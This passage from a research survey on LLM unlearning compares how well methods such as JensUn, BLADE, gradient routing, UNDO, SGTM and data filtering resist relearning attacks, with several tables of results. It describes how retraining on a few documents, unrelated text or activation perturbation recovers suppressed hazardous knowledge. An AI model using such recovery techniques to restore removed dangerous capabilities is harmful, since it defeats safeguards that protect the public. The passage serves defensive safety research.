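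TOFU remains in use, and for some purposes fine-tuned facts are the right ones to test. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) consider a firm that fine-tunes a model on data from several owners, some of whom later ask for their data to be removed. They point out that many firms adapt an existing model because they can't afford to train one from scratch. The knowledge to be removed in this setting comes from fine-tuning, but it would be a mistake to cite the results as evidence about hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

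### Retraining on other subjects

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, found that retraining on public text from outside the forget set, and only loosely related to it, could restore forgotten knowledge. After retraining on general information about the Harry Potter series, an unlearned model again produced memorized passages word for word. That information doesn't contain the wording of the passages, so the model must have kept that wording through unlearning.

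In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared several methods under this kind of retraining, including their own, JensUn. They wrote 100 questions whose answers the models were meant to forget, 20 on each of five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. The answers are names, dates and places that are hard to guess, and the models had learned them in pretraining.

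They also scored strictly, generating 15 paraphrases of each question and asking each one both alone and after three retain questions with their answers. A question counted as remembered if another language model judged any of the responses correct. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the original model in the main experiments, got 76% with this scoring. Asking each question only once can make unlearning look much better than it is. In one comparison, the stricter scoring raised RMU's forget accuracy by 43 points.

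JensUn trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea" and to keep its original output on everything else. It measures both aims with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. Unlike KL, the Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Its gradient is also much smaller at the start of training. Singh and colleagues show that if the model gives the target token a probability q, the size of the gradient on the model's output scores is 2(1 − q) for KL but q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q) for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. At first the model is very unlikely to answer "No idea", so q is tiny. With q = 0.001, the gradient is almost 2 for KL and about 0.007 for the Jensen-Shannon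 divergence. KL therefore changes the model sharply when the retain term has no gradient to counteract it, while JensUn can train for a long time without doing much damage.

A model can satisfy JensUn's objective by reliably answering "No idea", even if the knowledge remains in its weights. This makes JensUn a surprising candidate for true removal.

Singh and colleagues retrained each unlearned model on one of two sets of questions. The first had 200 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as geography, biology and sport, none of them about the forgotten events. The second was the 400 retain questions used in unlearning, which cover subjects close to the forgotten events. For the Challenger disaster, for example, one such subject is the Apollo 11 mission. The next table shows the share of questions about the forgotten events that each model answered.

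| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on general knowledge | After retraining on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL toward a refusal | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 unlearning steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 unlearning steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The first three rows are for 200 unlearning steps. Doubling the number changed them very little.

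Retraining on questions about geography and sport doesn't teach a model about the Cod Wars, so gradient difference and the KL method had only hidden the answers. Both methods had left models that tended to repeat a single token. The retraining probably undid this tendency, since practice at answering any question may be enough to stop it. Singh and colleagues also tried NPO combined with sharpness-aware minimization, a training technique meant to make unlearning hold up under later weight changes, but couldn't get it to work well on their questions. After 400 steps it left 15% of the answers accessible, and retraining raised this to 58%.

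RMU looks robust in the table, with a rise of only two points after retraining on general knowledge. Yet Deeb and Roger recovered nearly everything from RMU models by retraining on forgotten facts. A method can resist retraining on unrelated data and still fail when retrained on forget examples, so the last two columns can't replace a test on forget examples. The 3% for JensUn has the same limitation.

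### A few forget texts, or a few from another subject

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that retraining on a handful of examples restored most of the accuracy that unlearning had removed on the WMDP biology questions.

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a newer family of methods that steer a model's internal representations. They replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents a concept, such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. They found this vector by training a simple classifier to distinguish activations for prompts with the concept from those for prompts without it. One variant, representational addition, adds the vector to the activations for forget text. The other, representational ablation, removes the component of those activations along the vector. They built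 these variants to study side effects, such as whether the unlearned model becomes more truthful, and did not claim that the variants are robust.

They unlearned the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material together from Zephyr-7B, then retrained on three kinds of text: forget documents, related documents from the same general field, and Wikipedia articles. The first two brought the knowledge back, but Wikipedia did not. Similarly, Singh and colleagues found a small rise for RMU after retraining on general knowledge.

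Recovery after retraining on only five documents was uneven. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 63.9% and guessing would score 25%.

| Variant and concept | Before retraining | After five biology documents | After five cybersecurity documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, random vector | 26.8% | 59.0% | 58.1% |
| Addition, truthfulness | 29.7% | 25.3% | 34.3% |
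| Addition, sentiment | 26.5% | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| Addition, refusal | 26.2% | 44.8% | 28.1% |
| Ablation, truthfulness | 39.8% | 63.8% | 63.0% |
| Ablation, sentiment | 38.8% | 58.1% | 53.2% |
| Ablation, refusal | 48.3% | 61.5% | 61.6% |

(Ablation with a random vector hardly unlearned anything, leaving accuracy at 60.5%.)

The biology column is an imperfect held-out test because the forget documents include papers from which experts wrote the test questions, so five of them could contain a few answers. They could hardly contain enough to double the score on 1,273 questions, but the cybersecurity column is better evidence because it avoids this problem. Computer security documents contain no virology, yet in the first row retraining on them restored almost as much biology knowledge as retraining on the biology documents did. Unlearning had apparently suppressed both subjects in the same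 way, and retraining on either one undid it. This is in effect the T/V design applied to whole subjects instead of single facts.

Retraining on biology documents lowered the score of Truthfulness with the addition variant, but this may not mean that the unlearning succeeded. The same retraining also lowered the model's general MMLU score from 54.9% to 47.4%, so it may have damaged the model. Dang and colleagues then changed the weights in a different way, to cancel the average difference between the activations of the unlearned and the original model, and biology accuracy rose to 62.8%. A correction this simple can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the knowledge was still in the model and the five-document test had failed to detect it.

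These variants can be compared with each other because they all started from the same model and underwent the same retraining. Their numbers can't be compared directly with Deeb and Roger's, because WMDP-Deduped has far fewer questions than the benchmark Dang and colleagues used. Their table also doesn't give the accuracy of an original model after the same retraining, which is needed to calculate a recovery rate.

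### Retraining on the whole forget set

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, are unusually frank about their own method. BLADE alternates between repairing performance on the retain set and taking a small step of forgetting. The forgetting step makes the model less certain about each token of the forget text, and it stops as soon as the uncertainty reaches a set fraction of the maximum:

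L_forget = average over tokens of max(0, τ · ln V − H)

Here H is the entropy of the model's prediction (its uncertainty, in nats), V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. When H exceeds τ · ln V, the loss for that token is zero, so the token no longer contributes to training.

The method did well against users who can only send prompts. On a model with 1 billion parameters and three TOFU forget sets, two jailbreak prompts succeeded between 2% and 3% of the time, compared with more than 50% for the weakest rival. It was less robust to retraining. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models for one pass over the forget set, a score that combines forgetting with general usefulness fell by 69% on average. For PDU, a rival method that also treats retained performance as a constraint, the score fell by 61%.

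BLADE scored between 0.80 and 0.85 in every setting before retraining, so the average drop leaves it at about 0.25. SimNPO scored about the same on the smaller model without any retraining, and its models still gave the answers they were meant to forget a probability of around 0.85. PDU started lower than BLADE and, by the same rough arithmetic, ended at about 0.30. The gap between BLADE and PDU after retraining is therefore small, and the retraining experiment used only one random seed.

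Toufikuzzaman and colleagues retrained the model on all the forgotten biographies and then asked it about those same biographies, so the test had no held-out data. A model that had never seen the biographies would also learn some of the answers this way, so the fall alone doesn't show that BLADE had hidden the knowledge. It does show that someone who already has the deleted data can teach it back to the model with little retraining.

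BLADE's design is better evidence of hiding. It freezes the original weights and trains only small add-on matrices (about 0.2% of the parameters for a 7-billion-parameter model). Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list it as an advantage that switching the add-on off leaves the original model intact, which makes mistakes easy to reverse. But anyone who receives the add-on as a separate file can also get all the knowledge back without any training. The researchers themselves suggest that BLADE forgets just enough to meet its target, and they propose adding an adversary to the training as a remedy.

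### The claim of lasting removal

Singh and colleagues make the most ambitious claim of this group, describing JensUn's forgetting as "almost irreversible" in their subtitle. They support this with two experiments on held-out forget questions.

In one test, researchers retrained the unlearned model on all the questions about two of the five historical subjects and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of the 60 held-out questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600, and 9 (15%) after 1,000. The original model had scored 76% on the full set of 100 questions, so if these 60 were about as hard as the rest, roughly a fifth of the knowledge had become accessible again.

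The other experiment covered only one subject. After unlearning, the model could answer none of the 20 questions about Salem. Singh and colleagues retrained separate copies on 2, 5 or 10 of these questions for 1,000 steps, and the copies then answered 0 of 18, 1 of 15 and 1 of 10 of the remaining questions, respectively. Leakage would only have raised these scores, so it can't explain why they are so low.

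On the face of it, 15% is a far better result than the recovery rates above 88% that Deeb and Roger found. Both experiments tested pretrained facts that were absent from the retraining data. But they differ in ways that could account for part of the gap:

- Singh and colleagues retrained on at most 40 facts, Deeb and Roger on 628. A larger set gives the model many more chances to unlearn its habit of avoiding the answers.
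- Deeb and Roger split their facts at random, while the two-subject experiment held back whole subjects. A model that hides each subject separately could pass it. The Salem experiment covers this possibility, though with very few questions: 1 correct answer out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 40%.
- A four-option question can detect a faint preference for the right answer. An open question detects knowledge only if the model actually produces the name or date, and JensUn trains it to say "No idea" instead. The many paraphrases make up for some of this lost sensitivity.

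Singh and colleagues also don't specify whether these experiments used the model with 200 or 400 unlearning steps. This matters because retraining on the retain set had brought the 200-step model to 23% and the 400-step model to only 3%.

They did test one other change to the 400-step model's weights, quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Quantization can bring back knowledge after some unlearning methods, since rounding may wipe out the small adjustments that hid it. At both 8 and 4 bits per weight, the model still answered none of the forgotten questions.

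The largest gap in the evidence is that JensUn was the only method given the held-out tests. Gradient difference recovered to about 50% after general-knowledge retraining, so Singh and colleagues' retraining setup can bring knowledge back in some models. But without results for RMU or gradient difference on the same 60 questions, it is impossible to tell how much of the 15% is due to JensUn and how much to a mild test. Retraining the original model on the same two subjects would also make it possible to calculate a proper recovery rate. Until someone runs those comparisons, JensUn is the most promising of the recent methods on held-out pretrained facts, but the evidence is limited to 100 history questions and models with no more than 8 billion parameters.

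## Models trained so that knowledge is absent or removable

An unlearning method applied to a finished model has to remove knowledge that training has spread through the weights in an unplanned way. Researchers who train the model themselves can instead keep the forget set out of the training data, or decide in advance which weights will hold the knowledge and delete those weights afterwards. They can also train a reference model without the forget set to measure how fast a model learns the material when it has no earlier knowledge to recover.

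Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so most of these experiments use harmless forget sets, such as children's stories about trees or text in Korean, and models with fewer than 300 million parameters. The largest models have 6.9 billion.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every token can change nearly every weight. Gradient routing lets the researcher decide which weights learn from which tokens. At a chosen layer, Cloud and colleagues replace each activation a with

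m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where m is a number that the researcher sets for each token, and stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient pass backwards. The two terms add up to a, so the model's prediction doesn't change. Only the learning does, because the gradient that flows back through this activation shrinks by the factor m. With m = 1 the token teaches the earlier weights as usual, and with m = 0 it teaches them nothing by this path. A negative m pushes them the wrong way, towards a worse prediction.

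An experiment with a single word shows why this might help with unlearning. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model on educational web pages. Whenever the next token was "California", they let the gradient through only one of the many numbers that pass from layer to layer. After training, "California" was the token most closely tied to that number. "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also near the top, although the researchers had routed only "California".

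Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that training on routed tokens builds useful features in the chosen region, and that these features also help predict related tokens. The error on the related tokens is then small, which leaves little gradient to build the same features elsewhere.

Absorption is also their reason for preferring gradient routing to filtering out the forget data. Both methods need labels that mark this data, and labels are never complete. A filtered model learns in full from every document the filter missed, whereas a routed model may store much of what it learns from those documents in the region that the developer will delete.

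They turned this into an unlearning procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA):

1. Expand: add new, randomly initialized neurons to some of the layers. For the children's stories, they added 64 to each of the first five layers.
2. Route: train the whole model from scratch on all the data, but reduce or reverse what the original neurons in those layers learn from forget tokens.
3. Ablate: delete the added neurons, then train very briefly on retain data to repair the damage. They used 64 retain stories, and the best result usually came within two steps.

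Words more typical of the forget set were routed more strongly. "Tree" never appears in the retain stories, so it got the extreme value, m = −0.75. "Bird" appears about four times as often in forest stories as in the others, and its m, calculated from its published weighting, is 0.27. "Mom" is common in all the stories and got 0.99, so it was trained almost as usual.

With a negative m, the original neurons get worse at predicting "tree" while the added ones get better. Cloud and colleagues describe this as a possible "internal tug of war". As with the virology model, they checked whether the deletion had merely made the model avoid the routed words, and preliminary measurements suggested it hadn't. Compared with a model that had never seen the forest stories, the ERA model did worse on the unrouted words of those stories and better on the routed ones.

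### The forest stories

In the main test, a model with 28 million parameters trained for one pass over 400,000 children's stories, a fifth of them forest stories. Cloud and colleagues compared ERA with filtering, RMU, and a modular design called DEMix. DEMix gives each layer one block of neurons for retain text and another for forget text, and the researchers deleted the forget blocks after training. They then calculated each method's robust unlearning score after retraining on 64 forest stories.

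They also varied how many of the forest stories had a label. An unlabelled forest story counted as a retain story throughout training and unlearning, as it would if a real filter had missed it. The held-out stories always had correct labels.

When every forest story was labelled, filtering resisted retraining best. After correction for the general damage it caused, ERA did only as well as RMU. Applying RMU on top of ERA worked better than either did alone.

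With some labels missing, ERA beat filtering both before and after retraining. DEMix failed completely, and deleting its forget blocks improved its predictions on forest stories in every setting with missing labels. The forget blocks had trained only on the few labelled stories, while the retain blocks had learned from all the rest, including the unlabelled forest stories. Only one of the two blocks is active at a time, so the forget block cannot absorb anything from an unlabelled story. DEMix's failure is therefore indirect evidence for the absorption explanation.

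ERA also raises retain loss, in proportion to the amount of data routed. Some of its high forget loss could therefore come from damage caused by the deletion, which complicates the comparison with filtering. But ERA beats filtering when there are fewer labels, and in those settings less data is routed and the deletion does less damage, so damage is a weaker explanation for ERA's advantage.

A more serious weakness is that the comparison included only one conventional unlearning method, RMU, and no simple one such as gradient difference. This matters because the negative m makes part of ERA a form of gradient ascent during the original training. Cloud and colleagues did train a control model with the same added neurons, deletion and repair but no routing. Deleting its neurons had a negligible effect, so ERA's effect depends on the routing. But the control also lacked the reversed learning,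 so we can't tell from it how much of the effect comes from storing knowledge in a separate place and how much from pushing the original neurons away from it. A model with reversed learning and no added neurons would have helped to separate the two.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. Cloud and colleagues report that choosing the data to route, the region that receives it and the strength of the mask makes it hard to balance forgetting against retained performance. For the virology model described earlier, they hand-picked just 20 tokens to route.

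Another experiment by Cloud and colleagues shows that even perfect filtering has limits. They trained a small network to compress pictures of the handwritten digits 5 to 9 into a short code. Although the network had never seen the digits 0 to 4, its code for them kept enough detail for a second network to redraw them with an average error of 0.08, the same as for 5 to 9. Drawing a 4 takes much the same knowledge of strokes as drawing a 7. When they added a penalty that forced the first network to use its code sparingly, the error on the unseen digits rose to 0.27.

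They make the same argument about biology, where a model might learn enough from general texts alone to help with a weapon, and a filter broad enough to prevent this could make the model useless for biology. In principle, routing could isolate a narrower set of abilities, but they did not test this with dangerous knowledge.

### Same outputs, different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning an ordinary model until it behaves exactly like a filtered one also makes it robust to retraining. Matching behavior in this way is the usual aim in privacy work. If filtering gives the most robust result, such fine-tuning might achieve the same robustness with less compute.

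The original model had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the forget set. The reference model had the same design but was trained on only the English. In a second experiment, the retain set was addition and subtraction, and the forget set was multiplication and division.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model to copy the reference model's next-token probabilities, on both retain and forget text, until the two nearly agreed. They trained a third model from random weights in the same way. All three models then behaved almost identically. They retrained each model on forget data for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates, and recorded the fastest recovery for each.

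The original model relearned Korean and multiplication quickly, even though it matched the reference model almost perfectly. The model that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the reference model.

Both copies had the same teacher and ended with nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The original model's weights already contained knowledge of Korean, while the other copy's did not. To imitate a teacher without that knowledge, the original model only had to stop using it, and once the outputs matched, nothing in the training pushed the model to remove it.

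This is the clearest evidence so far that a model's outputs can't show that knowledge has been removed. Most unlearning methods train toward an approximation of the reference model's behavior. Here the model was fine-tuned to match the reference model itself, yet the knowledge stayed in the weights. A better loss function on the outputs probably wouldn't have removed it.

### Distilling an unlearned model

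The same experiment suggests that distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, could be a remedy. A student with random starting weights can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal, so it shouldn't learn Korean from a teacher that doesn't reveal its knowledge of Korean in its outputs. The teacher doesn't need to be a true reference model. An ordinary unlearned model might work, even though its own weights still hold the knowledge.

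Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on forget text. They applied each method to the original model and distilled the result into a fresh network of the same design. Every student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and some relearned almost as slowly as the model trained on filtered data.

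The result depends on the teacher, because distillation can keep knowledge the teacher suppresses out of the student but can't correct the teacher's failures. RMU did worst in the arithmetic experiment, where its unlearned teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems but only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. MaxEnt's teacher solved 1.3% and 80%, respectively.

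Compared with filtering, the method needs very few labels. The unlearning step used less than 0.01% of the training data as labelled examples, and the distillation ran on unlabelled text. But training a fresh student costs about as much as training the model again. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher:

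θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the student is the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it is a newly initialized network. Distillation then continues until the student regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the training data once.

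A larger α made the models more robust but lengthened the repair. For Korean, robustness and repair time rose roughly in proportion, and α = 0.2 already helped noticeably. For arithmetic, robustness improved little below about α = 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. This suggests that the whole network must be damaged enough that it has to rebuild what it needs, because the teacher then guides it to rebuild only the retained abilities.

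At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and Lee and colleagues report that it used 60–80% of the compute. However, they count compute in training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model over some text takes a third as much compute as training a model of that size on it. Including the teacher raises the range to roughly 80–107%, so UNDO may save more labelling than compute. A company that already distills its models to make them cheaper to run would have little extra work, since it would only have to unlearn the teacher first.

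On the two invented tasks, UNDO also beat several methods designed to resist retraining, including sharpness-aware minimization, after both 40 and 500 steps. The test on a real pretrained model was less convincing. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, Google's open model, with the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material as the forget set, then tried seven kinds of retraining. UNDO slowed recovery every time, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between robustness and retained ability.

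Lee and colleagues blame this result on too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma was originally trained on. This is plausible because a damaged student needs a lot of text to recover the rest of its knowledge. A much longer and more expensive run is needed to find out whether UNDO keeps its advantage on large models.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, returned to gradient routing and tried to reduce its damage. Their version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of every layer for the forget set. In a typical setting, this is one of 32 attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between words) and 64 of a few thousand neurons. What happens in training then depends on the label:

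- Labelled forget text changes only the reserved weights.
- Labelled retain text runs through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole model as usual.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

The earlier method blocks gradients at the activations, which also distorts the gradients reaching every layer before them. SGTM computes all the gradients normally, then discards the updates to weights that shouldn't learn from the text. Unlike ERA on the forest stories, SGTM uses no reversed learning, so if it works, gradient ascent can't be the reason.

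The first test used a model of 64 million parameters and children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. When Shilov and colleagues hid 20% of the Spanish among the unlabelled text, the model read 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the deletion, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This percentage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With filtering, it would be 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

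In a test of the mechanism without any masking, Spanish text still produced its largest relative updates in the reserved weights, and English text in the others. This is more direct evidence for absorption than the original paper had. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the rest of the network, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up there.

Like ERA, SGTM raises the retain loss. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the SGTM model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

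For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which can make mistakes, labeled the articles. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

The table gives each method's loss as a compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to do equally well on that subject. The aim is a high penalty on biology, the knowledge being removed, and a low one on everything else. The last column shows how many retraining steps brought the biology loss back to that of the unfiltered model.

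| Method | Penalty, biology | Penalty, related subjects | Penalty, general knowledge | Retraining steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

(The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they spent the same amount of training on fewer subjects.)

The RMU model's biology loss returned to normal after 50 steps of retraining. Each step used about 260,000 biology tokens, so recovery took 13 million tokens, compared with 92 million for SGTM. The original training data for an ordinary model contained roughly 137 million biology tokens. The SGTM and strictly filtered models needed about two-thirds of that amount to recover, while the RMU model needed about a tenth. This result would be expected if most of the knowledge was absent from the SGTM and filtered models but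 hidden in the RMU model.

The tie between SGTM and the strict filter makes SGTM look more robust than it is, because the SGTM model started with slightly worse general knowledge and a weaker model may relearn more slowly. Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at about the same general loss as the SGTM model. SGTM then took about as many steps to relearn as the weak filter, and stayed ahead of the strict filter only for roughly the first 100 steps. Its biology loss also fell faster at the start than the weakly filtered model's, which they interpreted as a sign that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

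For Wikipedia, the weak filter looks like the better choice if the goal is resistance to retraining. It resisted retraining for almost as long as SGTM and did much less harm to performance on medicine and chemistry. Before retraining, SGTM has higher biology loss for any given loss on other subjects. The Spanish test is stronger evidence for SGTM, because the labels missed a known share of the forget set and this made filtering less effective.

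SGTM could also give a developer two models from one training run, a full version for trusted users and a reduced version for everyone else. The standard settings don't achieve this because the full version learns biology too inefficiently, with a penalty of 85% even before the deletion. With looser masking and a larger reserved region, the penalty on biology was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it. This pair of models is more useful, though the reduced version retains more biology knowledge than a model trained with either filter.

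All of this evidence comes from measuring loss in small models. Shilov and colleagues point out that their models are too weak for a meaningful test on WMDP, and that biology's share of Wikipedia is probably larger than the share of dangerous material in real training data.

### Filtering at 6.9 billion parameters

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models large enough to answer WMDP questions. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They stopped training at that point because the unfiltered model had reached about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, which was high enough to show an effect.

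Their filter used a list of technical terms that a language model drew up from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. It flagged any document with at least two of these terms. The strong version deleted all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the selected text used in the final stage of training. A weaker version passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

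The filter deletes a lot of harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, it catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they preferred to delete too much rather than too little. They saw no loss of ability on standard tests outside biology.

They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training. Circuit breaking trains small add-on matrices so that forget text produces activations unrelated to the original ones, while activations for other text stay the same. It resembles RMU, and one version also used latent adversarial training. Before any retraining, the two approaches looked about equally good. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on multiple-choice questions, while filtering gave lower scores, no better than chance, when the model had to judge each answer separately.

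O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models for two passes through the whole biology forget set. This took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than in any earlier study they compared. The filtered models resisted the retraining for more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking.

The filtered models are reference models, so retraining them measures how fast a model learns the subject for the first time. The test is also strict, because any leakage from the forget documents to the WMDP questions would make filtering look less effective.

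The methods differed even more clearly after retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The text had nothing to do with biological weapons, so it can't have taught the circuit-broken models the answers. Circuit breaking had only hidden them. Dang and colleagues, by contrast, found that Wikipedia text did not bring back the knowledge in their models, but they used other unlearning methods, and the length of the retraining may also have differed.

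Filtering did fail one of the tests. When O'Brien and colleagues disturbed the activations directly, without changing any weights, the filtered models did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions. They did not do as well when they had to judge each answer separately, so the disturbance may have helped them exploit tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than use any knowledge of biology. For example, always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, well above chance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 for the multiple-choice test.

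O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology instead of just keeping them ignorant. They had another language model rewrite the forget documents with errors, then added the rewritten versions to the final stage of training. This didn't help. The models were perhaps slightly slower to learn the true facts later, but their scores often went up. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

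The result is limited evidence about more capable systems. The models were weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained as chatbots. The tests cover factual questions about one subject, and better retraining might succeed sooner. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good training data is harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

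### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents means either losing harmless text or missing short dangerous passages, and a model can learn from those short passages. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, picked up some basic French from occasional French sentences in its English training documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They chose medicine as the forget set and biology as the closely related knowledge to keep. A classifier marks the medical tokens in each document, and the model then trains in one of two ways. With loss masking, the model gets the marked tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a blank symbol, so the model never gets them as input. Loss masking keeps sentences readable, but it may let the model learn some medicine from the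 context.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, both kinds of filter ranged in strictness, each deleting between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering always left the model better at biology than the other kind of filter did.

After token removal, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the compute. After document filtering, it did as well as one trained with about a 30th. Both kinds of filter had a larger effect on larger models. The weak filter's 95% penalty on Wikipedia biology is equivalent to training with about a 20th of the compute, and SGTM's 99% penalty to about a 100th. Document filtering had roughly similar effects in the two studies, although the subjects and models differed.

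The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the gap between the two filters. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size in this kind of training, so the smallest model would have used about 1/900 as much compute as the largest. The ratio therefore probably depends on extrapolating the curve for unfiltered models below the smallest one. The ratio is also based on loss, which this kind of filtering affects most directly.

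For that reason, Rathi and Radford also question the largest models directly. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. When asked common health questions in free form, models trained with token filtering answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Document filtering had a weaker effect.

They report that filtering was ten times as robust to retraining as a leading unlearning method. The other two groups found similar ratios. SGTM and strict filtering withstood seven times as many retraining steps as RMU, and the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models did more than ten times as well as circuit breaking. The agreement is somewhat informative because the groups used different subjects, model sizes and filters, but each ratio depends on the unlearning method chosen for comparison.

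Token filtering still needs a good classifier. Rathi and Radford found that label errors make it less effective, and that a stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier if there is enough compute, though it removes more text. They tested filtering on medical knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. Medical knowledge also makes up far more of the web than weapons knowledge does, so it is unclear how well the ratios would apply to weapons.

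### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when it appears in the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, then asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering removes facts about viruses but leaves the general ability to find an answer in a passage, without which a model would be of little use.

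Circuit breaking did prevent this, because it disturbs the processing of any text on the subject, whatever its source. Combined with filtering, it gave the best protection in most tests. But all the models failed, including those with both defences, when O'Brien and colleagues retrained them and then supplied the abstract.

Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness, though they didn't test for it. How much it matters depends on who has the documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can already find the right paper gains less from a model that only repeats what it says. But a capable model might also explain the paper or combine it with others, and their questions don't measure that.

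## Why the knowledge returns: studies of weights and representations

Retraining can show that a model still holds knowledge it should have lost, but not why so little training brings it back. To find out, researchers have compared the weights and activations of models before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. They have proposed four main explanations and a remedy based on each. The explanations overlap a good deal, and some of the remedies have been through much harder tests than others.

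### A sharp peak in the forget loss

The forget loss can be thought of as the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights. Unlearning moves the model uphill. If it stops on a narrow peak, a short move in almost any direction leads back down, whereas on a broad plateau retraining has to move the weights much further. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) plotted the forget loss around a Zephyr-7B model that had unlearned the WMDP biology material with NPO, and found a sharp peak.

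Their remedy is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training technique that other researchers had developed to help models generalize. Let F(θ) be whatever the unlearning method tries to minimize, such as the NPO loss. SAM minimizes the worst value of F in a small neighbourhood instead:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ) ] + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here δ is a change to the weights, standing in for a retraining attempt, and ρ is the largest size it can have. Finding the worst δ exactly would cost too much, so SAM treats F as a straight slope near θ. The worst change is then a step of length ρ up the gradient, which turns the bracket into roughly

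F(θ) + ρ · ‖∇F(θ)‖

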